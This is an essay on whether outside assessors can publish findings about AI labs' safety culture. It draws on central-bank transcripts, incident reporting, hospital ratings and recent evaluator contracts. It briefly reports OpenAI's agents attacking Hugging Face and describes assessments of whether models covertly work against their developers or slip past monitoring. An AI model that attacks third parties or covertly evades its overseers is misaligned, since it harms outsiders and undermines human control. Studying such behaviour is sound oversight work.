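The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. From the 1970s its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives contained typed transcripts of almost everything. The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

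Greenspan had warned Congress of this, saying that members needed to be able to test half-formed ideas and that publicity would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Supporters of confidential culture assessments make a similar argument.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested whether he was right. They compared the four years before the revelation with the four years after it, using software that sorts speech into topics by which words tend to appear together. They mainly studied the 19 members who were serving when the news came out. They analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they'd had weeks to prepare. In the second, they discussed what to do about interest rates, usually in response to a proposal from Greenspan.

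Discussion of interest rates became more scripted after 1993. The average member spoke 30 percent more words but asked 29 percent fewer questions and made 16 percent fewer separate statements. Members also quoted many more numbers in both parts of the meeting. Some of the change might not be real, because the Federal Reserve also began lightly editing the transcripts for readability, which could have removed small interruptions. The economy and the way economists talked about it were changing too.

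The researchers therefore compared newcomers with members who had about 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve. Both groups attended the same meetings, but the newcomers had more to gain or lose from what outsiders would eventually think of them. If publicity changes behaviour because people care about their careers, it should change the newcomers' behaviour more.

It did, in two opposite ways. In the prepared part of the meeting, newcomers increased their use of numbers by more than the veterans did, and the gap came to 48 percent of the average level before 1993. They also moved away from the topics their colleagues were discussing. This suggests that they were doing more homework. But in the discussion of interest rates, they cut back their questions by 52 percent and their statements by 34 percent on the same measure, kept to fewer topics, and became slightly less likely to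 disagree with Greenspan. (The tendency to agree was there before any transcripts came out. A former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank had remarked in the 1980s that a young president with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors.)

The finding on disagreement is the weakest of these. The change was about 3.5 percent, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers sorted speech into 70 topics instead of 40, or when they used an earlier hand-made record of who had disagreed aloud. The drop in questions is larger and probably more worrying for safety, because a person who stops asking questions may never find out that there was something to disagree with.

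Hansen and colleagues think the extra preparation outweighed the conformity. They reason that if a member says something informative, colleagues will take up the same topics later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan. But a newcomer who sticks to what everyone is already discussing will also match the topics of the next meeting, without influencing anybody. The researchers also test whether topics from the prepared part of a meeting turn up in the later part. That test is less prone to this problem, but its results for Greenspan are weak. They add that their findings do not prove interest rate decisions got better.

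According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Washington-based governors of the Federal Reserve cast 208 dissenting votes on the committee between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993. The drop probably had a cause other than the publication of transcripts, such as Greenspan's growing dominance. The presidents of the regional banks, whose words went into the same transcripts, dissented 72 times between 1994 and 2013, and Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out the governors other than Greenspan.

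The transcripts name every speaker, so the members lost source confidentiality completely, though with a five-year delay. A published finding about safety culture, such as "researchers at this lab hesitate to challenge launch dates", does not identify anyone who was interviewed. The study is therefore good evidence against publishing staff interviews, which hardly anybody proposes, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when an assessor publishes conclusions and protects its sources.

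The Bank of England has since found a way to reduce the conflict. Its rate-setters held a free discussion one day and read prepared statements the next, and the Bank decided to publish transcripts of only part of the proceedings. An assessor could similarly keep its exploratory conversations with managers private and publish its conclusions.

### Incident reports and anonymous surveys

People who defend confidential assessment often point to aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, began asking pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards and mistakes. It soon concluded that they would be more willing to report to an agency that couldn't suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA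 has received well over a million reports.

NASA removes the names of the pilot and the airline before it puts a report in its public database. The scheme therefore combines source confidentiality, a kind of finding confidentiality, a neutral recipient and protection from punishment, and we can't tell from its success which of these matters most. But a pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude is presumably thinking about her own licence, not the airline's image. Her relief at staying anonymous therefore seems a poor reason to conceal which airline has a fatigue problem.

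In the United States, a 2005 law protects the reports that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations, including the identities of both the hospital and the nurse who wrote the report. This is much closer to keeping findings confidential than to protecting only individual sources. The law responds to the fear that lawyers will use a hospital's own analysis of a mistake to sue it. AI labs have the same worry, which is a reason to limit how courts can use a finding. A legislature could do that without keeping the finding secret.

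From 2003 the NHS in England collected incident reports nationally without the names of staff or patients, and for years it published how many incidents each named trust had reported. It told readers to treat a high number as a sign of openness rather than danger. Staff kept reporting, and the national total rose. This is some evidence that people will report problems when their organisation's figures are published without their own names. The evidence isn't strong, because trusts had to report the most serious incidents from 2010, and because a count is less embarrassing than an account of what happened.

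Survey researchers can test the effect of anonymity more cleanly by randomly promising it to some people and not to others. They usually find that people admit to more embarrassing or forbidden behaviour, such as cheating or taking drugs, when nobody can connect the answer with them. The promise makes little difference to how people answer harmless questions. A long and solemn promise can even make people less willing to answer, perhaps because it suggests there is something to fear.

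These experiments are only about source confidentiality. In a typical one, the researchers intend to publish the totals whatever they promise each respondent, so people who become more candid do so knowing that the overall result will be public. The NHS Staff Survey likewise keeps individual answers confidential and publishes the overall results. This research therefore doesn't support keeping the findings on a company secret.

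### Managers have their own reasons to hold back

Defenders of confidentiality can reasonably reply that anonymity protects engineers but not leaders. An engineer can describe a rushed safety test without suffering if the company looks bad, because her interests are separate from her employer's. Anonymity doesn't protect the head of research, because the finding describes their own record. If a lab has only five leaders, readers of a published finding that "the leadership ignored warnings" can tell who is meant even without names.

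Managers also control much of what an assessor can see. They decide which documents to hand over first, which meetings to suggest, and whether to mention a near miss that was never logged. A manager can answer every question while volunteering nothing. An assessor may never know what she missed, so this loss of candour would be hard to measure even if it were large.

The Wisconsin experiment offers some support for this reply. Managers whose hospitals appeared in the public report were more hostile to it than managers who received private reports were to theirs. They rated the validity of the data at 2.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 in the private group. In the public group only, the worse a hospital's maternity score, the less its managers believed the data. Hibbard and colleagues describe anger and distrust. When they asked the public-report hospitals how their scores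 would improve, 62 percent mentioned real improvement work, but 15 percent expected to improve only by changing how they coded their records.

The Alliance didn't need the angry managers' cooperation, because its ratings used data that Wisconsin already collected on hospital patients. An assessor of safety culture does need managers to cooperate, at least when watching leaders make decisions. If the Alliance had relied on interviews with those managers, its second report might have been much less informative than its first.

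So the reply has some force, but its strength depends on where the evidence comes from. A manager's reluctance can spoil an interview with that manager, but it has little effect on an anonymous survey of all staff, provided the assessor runs the survey and the company can't choose who receives it. Incident logs and launch approvals are in between, since a company can edit them before the visit but risks being caught if its staff know what they originally contained.

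Managers also have a motive to hide problems when an assessment is confidential. A chief executive can have a lot to lose if the findings go to the board, an insurer or a regulator, even if they are never made public. The candour argument for confidentiality therefore depends on how much more managers hide from an assessor who publishes than from one who reports privately to the people who can fire them. For most managers the difference may be fairly small. It is likely to be larger at a company that is about to raise money or sell shares to the public, where bad press could cost the company much more than criticism from its board.

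### From hospitals and central banks to safety culture

Hospital scores are a poor proxy for a culture assessment in some respects. Haemorrhages after childbirth can be counted, and a hospital with too many of them can adopt well-known procedures to prevent them. When an assessor finds that staff are afraid to delay a launch, it is much less clear what managers should do. Publication can make them want to fix the problem even if they don't know how. If the Wisconsin hospitals improved because embarrassed managers applied a known remedy, the result may not carry over to problems without one.

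Wisconsin's hospitals also responded narrowly. They did more about maternity and heart care when the newspaper printed their scores in those areas, but their wider priorities looked no different from other hospitals'. A lab whose staff survey score is public will likewise probably work on the score, which it could raise without treating people better when they report problems.

There are also far fewer frontier labs than hospitals. An assessor can adjust a hospital's death rate for the age and illness of thousands of patients and say whether it is higher than expected. Nobody knows what level of reluctance to speak up is normal for a company that builds AI models, and five or six companies are too few to show this. This weakens the case for publishing a ranking, the format that seemed to work best in Wisconsin, more than the case for publishing findings in words.

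The transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee are a closer match for the part of an assessment in which outsiders watch senior people make an important decision. Deciding whether to release a model is like deciding whether to raise interest rates, in that the group is small, the chair has usually already decided, and junior members can suffer for being wrong in public. An assessor who wants to see real disagreement in such a meeting should probably not publish who said what. But the committee's members are among the most secure and prominent people in their profession, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a 26-year-old engineer would answer a questionnaire.

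The missing evidence would not be very hard to collect. A lab with a few thousand employees could have an outside firm survey all of them anonymously. The lab would tell a random half of its departments that the firm would publish their combined results under the lab's name, and tell the other half that their results would go only to the board. If the first half gave noticeably more favourable answers, or fewer of them replied, publication would have measurably reduced candour. The lab would have to keep both promises, and staff in the two groups would talk to each other, which would blur the result. A similar trial with managers would be harder because each lab has so few of them, yet their candour is most in doubt.

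## What may outside assessors publish about AI labs today?

An outside firm could test whether publication reduces candour only if a lab let it question staff and publish the results. So far, labs have mostly invited outsiders to examine their models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of outside work. Independent organisations test what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks, reviewers check the company's own testing methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their field. None of the three involves asking staff whether they could object to a launch.

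The projects that OpenAI has since announced with outside evaluators are not assessments of safety culture either. Outsiders might not know if a lab had commissioned one privately. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, came somewhat closer when it reviewed OpenAI's 2024 whistleblowing policy. It gave its findings to the company's leadership, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. But a policy is a poor guide to culture, because staff may be too afraid to use even an excellent procedure for raising concerns.

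Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, for many risks, a company's procedures and norms matter as much as the model does. One of its examples is how a company responds when a model behaves in a worrying way. An assessor who pursued that question far enough would be studying safety culture. A lab that agreed to a culture assessment would probably start from the contract it wrote for technical work, including the terms on publication.

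### What the contracts said in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI said that its outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and that it reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check the facts. Several testers have published reports after this review. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

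OpenAI also released extracts from its contracts, which are more revealing than the summary. Under one of them, a tester may publish research from the work only if the use is non-commercial, the text discloses no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing beforehand. In another, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the tester comes across on the job, as well as the terms of the contract itself. A tester who signed it therefore could not tell readers what it had agreed to keep confidential.

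That definition would cover an engineer's remark that her manager rushed a safety test, even though the remark gives competitors nothing to copy. Under a third, less restrictive extract, confidentiality ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. Employees' fear of their managers is not a trade secret, so an assessor with that clause could publish its findings on culture after two years. However, OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative and doesn't say which clauses appear together in the same contract.

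Other labs described their terms to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, for its comparison of eight companies. The entries below cover only tests of 2025 models and rely largely on the companies' own accounts.

| Company | What outside testers could publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their own reports, after the company's review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Tests they ran independently on a released model, without approval; work done before release, only with approval |
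| xAI | Their own reports, after the company's review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Their own reports, without approval, once the model was out |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish mentioned; the company's own experts rated the harms and wrote the reports, without naming the testers |

The institute's comparison has no information on external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, a Chinese company, has the most liberal stated terms, but the tester it named is a research academy under a government ministry. Whether that academy would publish an embarrassing result probably depends more on the ministry than on Z.ai.

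According to OpenAI's entry, for example, testers can publish freely about a model that anyone can use, but need permission when the lab has given them access that others don't have. This rule suits models because the lab eventually releases most of them, and outsiders can then repeat the tests. But a culture assessment draws mostly on things a lab never releases, such as staff meetings, so assessors would always need permission to publish almost everything in it.

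### Private reports and a public one

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes in unusual detail how an evaluator and several labs decided what to disclose. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risks from AI agents that they use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI.

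METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose about it, and METR wrote one public report covering all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

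This resembles DNB's mix of private findings and thematic reports, but the companies had more control than Dutch banks do because taking part was voluntary. METR considers the lack of a veto a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. It also says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report, apparently even after reading its private report and disliking it. The report covers four companies, and a reader cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out. METR presumably needed the option to leave to persuade companies to join an untried exercise. In a culture assessment, the labs with the worst findings would be the most likely to leave, so the published results would make the industry look healthier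 than it is.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note, and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

METR admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. Dropping such claims is good practice, but METR says in the same passage that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement calls. This dependence gave it a reason to drop weak claims that would annoy a company, but not those that would please one.

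Leaving out remarks about a company's attitude would damage a culture assessment more than it damaged METR's report. METR was assessing what AI agents could do and whether a company's monitoring would catch them, so it lost little by omitting such remarks. In a culture assessment, they are the evidence. The useful ones are often unflattering, and few are as easy to defend as a test result.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That makes the report less useful to a customer choosing between labs, but a ranking would have had little value anyway, because only four companies took part and each provided different information.

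### The redacted report on the Hugging Face attack

METR had less freedom when it investigated a single company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to find out what had happened. According to Reuters, they had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

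OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that when drafting, editing and deciding on redactions, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

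Readers of a voluntary report get what the evaluator thinks the lab will tolerate, because a lab that regrets inviting evaluators can decline to invite them next time. Changes of emphasis and tone matter little if the finding is that an agent sent a particular message at a particular time, but they matter much more if the finding is about people. For example, the same interviews could be summarised as "Staff are afraid to delay a launch" or "some staff would welcome more clarity about delaying a launch".

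The investigation was also small. Three people had six days, whereas a third-party culture assessment of one nuclear plant takes a full team about two weeks. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. With so many transcripts and so little time, the investigators could have said very little about how OpenAI's staff treat bad news, even if someone had asked them to.

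### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

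On 22 September OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would get time to fix a problem before an assessor published it, and could request redactions. OpenAI wanted assessors to ask, among other things, whether a team had followed the conditions in a safety case, the company's structured argument that it is managing the risks of an activity. This is close to a question about culture, because teams in a hurry are most likely to skip such conditions.

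The practice of giving a lab time to fix problems before publication comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the company has repaired it. This makes sense for a broken safeguard, since publishing the details could help an attacker. But learning that researchers feel rushed gives an outsider no means of attack. A lab also can't repair its culture in a few weeks, so an assessor who had to wait for the repair might wait for years.

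Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month. They wanted independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is one page long and, according to Reuters, does not specify how to conduct the evaluations. A company could have complied by hiring an assessor, even if it insisted on approving every word of the report.

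Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written in the same weeks, welcomed the companies' promises and called for assessments with public reports. It warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions about development. Publication alone would not solve the last problem, since a lab could publish a report in full and then ignore it.

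### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and a colleague named Wang. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to the company's work (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info with an external AI* that they had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group.

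The researchers dispute how the company handled the matter. All three had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, according to thezvi, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. Balesni later wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

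Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that handles dangerous technology has to enforce its confidentiality rules, and working on safety doesn't exempt anyone from them. But the researchers may have told evaluators things that the company had publicly promised to share with them.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on which account is true. An employee who hears that three people close to an outside investigation lost their jobs over information-sharing will be careful with the next investigator. She may be willing to follow the established procedures but not know whether they cover a frank answer about her manager. A lab that wanted a useful culture assessment would have to tell its staff in writing that answering an authorised assessor's questions never breaches confidentiality.

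### Who approves the text

Later that month Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking much more control over publication than their September promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

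The companies were worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Their concern is legitimate, particularly for companies that hope to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations. But another person told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

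That overlap should be smaller for culture. A finding that nobody challenges the head of research doesn't reveal how to train a model. But the proposed precautions would hinder a culture assessment more than a technical one. An engineer is unlikely to describe her manager honestly with another lab employee in the room, while an evaluator can still test a model with an employee watching. A ban on working at two labs at once would also make it harder for assessors to learn what is normal in the industry, which INPO's evaluators learn by visiting one plant after another.

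Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said the story did not describe all of its discussions accurately. It said it had made clear, in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. But with new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

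Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on the talks, the two companies were still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could reject a report by Faculty. Anthropic's assurance about evaluators it has worked with before would presumably cover METR, which had already worked inside the company. In an exercise initiated by a member of Anthropic's staff, METR looked for weaknesses from within the company, and it made some of the findings public for the first time in its risk report.

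A trial period for new evaluators sounds sensible, because a newcomer may not know which details are dangerous to publish. But an evaluator then has to win the lab's confidence before it can publish what it likes, and one whose first report is harsh may never win it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

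### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will judge the quality of some of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

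They also differ in whom they work for. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it finds. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The part of the September promises closest to safety culture is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and thezvi concludes that none of the four will do this.

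Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment that will begin in early December. OpenAI must approve each assessor beforehand and isn't paying Transluce for the work. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn nothing about the most advanced model it examines.

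But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. This arrangement looks a little like INPO's system. How well the arrangement works will depend on whether the committee uses the findings, which outsiders will find hard to judge.

The pilots have made one definite improvement on the terms in the 2025 contract extracts by letting assessors disclose the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls Apollo's freedom to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Readers who know what an assessor could not see are less likely to mistake a narrow assessment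 for a finding that the lab has no problems.

Critics focused on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

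OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is partly fair, and a pilot with published limits is better than no pilot, but there were also no standards when Altman made his promise.

### What the attestation clause would do to a culture assessment

A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are quite good for a technical study.

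The terms for conversations with staff are much stricter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, says that Apollo will have access only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

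The attestation rule is defensible for Apollo's own purpose. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that OpenAI's monitoring system misses a tenth of the company's AI agents. She might be wrong or out of date. Apollo can check the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm the figure, and either step will make its report more accurate.

Suppose an assessor interviews 40 researchers about safety culture, and 25 say they would hesitate to delay a launch. The assessor has no record to check, because the hesitation exists mainly in what people say about it. The assessor would have to ask OpenAI to attest that its researchers are afraid to delay launches. Managers may sincerely believe this is false. Even if they think it is true, their lawyers would probably advise them not to sign, because California is already suing the company over its culture and the statement would be very useful to the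 state's attorney general.

Whether the assessor could publish anyway depends on what counts as establishing a finding independently. The clause does little harm if 25 matching interviews are enough, but if the evidence has to come from somewhere other than employees, the assessor couldn't publish many findings on culture. Apollo's summary of the terms doesn't settle this. An anonymous survey might not count as a discussion with employees, which would be a strong reason to use one.

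Even under the strict reading, assessors could publish some findings. They could compare the planned length of safety tests with the time teams actually got, or count how often managers approved a launch over a written objection. These records show whether an organisation compromises on safety under pressure, but not how many people kept quiet about their concerns, because the files only include objections that someone raised.

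DNB, too, requires evidence beyond an interview, but it decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough, and the bank being assessed can't keep a finding out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

The clause could also expose sources. To ask for an attestation, the assessor must tell OpenAI which claim it wants confirmed, and OpenAI selected the employees who could have made that claim. If only six people on the list work on a model and the assessor asks about pressure on that team, OpenAI can infer that one of the six raised it. An employee who fears being identified would be safer saying nothing, and one who isn't on the list can't approach the assessors privately. Under these terms, the assessors could not serve as the kind of confidential channel that INPO expects a healthy plant to have.

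Apollo's right to report a refusal offers some protection. Readers would learn a good deal if an assessor could write that OpenAI had declined to attest to nine statements about launch pressure, but much less if the assessor could say only that some attestations were missing. In either case, the lab could give the respectable excuse that it doesn't attest to opinions.

Apollo did not negotiate these terms for a culture assessment, so it would be unfair to blame it for how they might affect one. But OpenAI says it wants the pilots to help establish best practices across the industry, and a clause that works well for monitoring records could easily end up in a contract for interviewing employees about fear. The first test may be the second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027, which would cover how the results of alignment tests influence decisions to release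 models. Transluce will probably have to ask the employees who reported bad results whether managers listened to them.

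## How would reputation, competition and law affect a lab's choice?

OpenAI could insist on terms like these because it had no legal duty to let Apollo talk to its staff. As long as assessments of safety culture are voluntary, a lab will agree to a public one only if it expects to do better by agreeing than by refusing. That depends on how customers, recruits, investors and regulators would react to a bad result, and on whether they would react to a refusal.

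### Why silence should look like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a well-known argument that good firms will publish voluntarily and leave the others little choice. Suppose five labs scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on culture assessments, and outsiders know the scores but not which lab got which. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume each lab scored the average, 50, so the lab with 90 gains by publishing. The four silent labs now average 40, so the lab with 70 publishes too. That lowers the average of the rest to 30, and the lab with 50 follows. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst lab stays silent and everyone can work out its score.

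If market pressure reliably led labs to publish their assessments, nobody would need to require it. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind the argument that market pressure is enough, and call them "often strong". Several look doubtful for AI labs.

A lab's managers may not know what their staff would tell an outsider, and the assessment is meant to find out. The assumption that a firm already knows how good it is may therefore not hold for safety culture. If the contract settles publication before the first interview, the lab has to take a risk on a result it hasn't seen.

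For labs to feel pressure to publish, readers also have to notice when a lab doesn't and assume the worst. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants usually kept their hygiene reports private until the law required them to post them. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule that made restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades, which suggests that most did not want to. Most chatbot users have presumably never wondered whether the chatbot's maker has had a culture assessment. No frontier lab seems to have published one, so not publishing is normal, and the first lab to publish would take the risk alone.

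Even a lab with a good score may prefer that no lab publishes its score. Cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, although some brands were less harmful than others, because the news would have hurt them all. At the best AI lab in the industry, a fifth of researchers might still say they would hesitate to delay a launch. Publishing that figure would alarm many people about AI, even if it was better than the figures at rival labs. The lab may also worry that readers will expect another score next year, when its score may have fallen back towards the average.

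### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A lab thinks there is a 30% chance that an assessor would find its culture weak. Publishing a strong result would benefit the lab by 10, through customers and recruits, and publishing a weak one would harm it by 50. Fixing the faults the assessor finds would be worth another 5 to the lab, whoever reads the report.

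Accepting a published assessment is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 5 − 0.3 × 50 = −3 to the lab, so it does better by declining, which is worth 0. It would accept a private assessment, which is worth 5.

Now suppose that refusing an assessment has a payoff of −6 for the lab, because a big customer or a regulator assumes the worst. The lab then accepts a published assessment, which has a payoff of −3. This holds only if the lab must choose between a published assessment and none. The right-hand column below assumes that outsiders penalise a confidential assessment as heavily as having none.

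| The lab's choice | No penalty for silence | Penalty of 6 for silence |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 0 | −6 |
| Private assessment | 5 | −1 |
| Published assessment | −3 | −3 |

Even with the penalty for secrecy, the lab would rather have a private assessment than a public one, and it would choose publication only if the penalty exceeded 8. In practice, outsiders would probably penalise a private assessment less than a refusal to be assessed, since a lab that says it brought in independent experts sounds responsible. Offering labs a confidential option may therefore get more of them assessed while removing most of the pressure to publish.

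A lab's choice depends heavily on its own estimate of its culture. With no penalty, a lab accepts publication if it puts the chance of a weak result below 0.25, and declines above that. The labs that volunteer will therefore tend to be confident, either because their cultures are the healthiest or because, like some of the banks DNB examined, they are the least self-aware.

A lab could do better still by commissioning the assessment without announcing it and publishing only a strong result, which is worth 5 + 7 = 12. Outsiders can guard against this only if they know an assessment has begun.

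A law requiring labs to publish any culture assessment they commission could backfire by leading them to commission fewer. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose whatever they learn choose to learn less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. In the example, such a law turns a 5 into a −3, and the lab stops commissioning assessments. A law that required both the assessment and its publication would not have this problem.

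The 5 also includes only the fixes' value to the lab. If staff are afraid to report a dangerous model, most of the harm may fall on people who have no dealings with the company. A refusal can therefore be in the lab's interest even when it is bad for everyone else.

### What public grades have done so far

Outsiders already grade AI labs in public, whether or not the labs cooperate. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policies. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey that the institute sent to each company. No company's average grade was higher than a C+.

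| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey | Has published a safety framework | Has published a whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No | No |
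| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, which seems to fit what Grossman and Milgrom would expect. But some of that is automatic, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and several others also reward openness. Z.ai scored only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba Cloud, so the survey indicator alone could have put Z.ai ahead.

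The last two columns fit the theory less well. Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes almost no effort, yet seven of the nine companies have not done it. If unravelling has not led most companies to publish something that easy, it is unlikely to lead them to publish findings on culture. xAI has published a safety framework but did not answer the survey, while Z.ai did the reverse. The theory assumes a single scale of quality, but companies have several things they could disclose and can choose the ones that suit them.

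It is hard to say how much the grades have changed companies' behavior. When the Future of Life Institute graded companies in summer 2025, OpenAI was the only one with a published whistleblowing policy, which it had released after press reports about its restrictive agreements with departing staff. Anthropic has since published one, and Meta has put out a more detailed safety framework and risen from sixth place to fourth. But European and American legal deadlines were also approaching, and the institute itself links the fuller frameworks to them.

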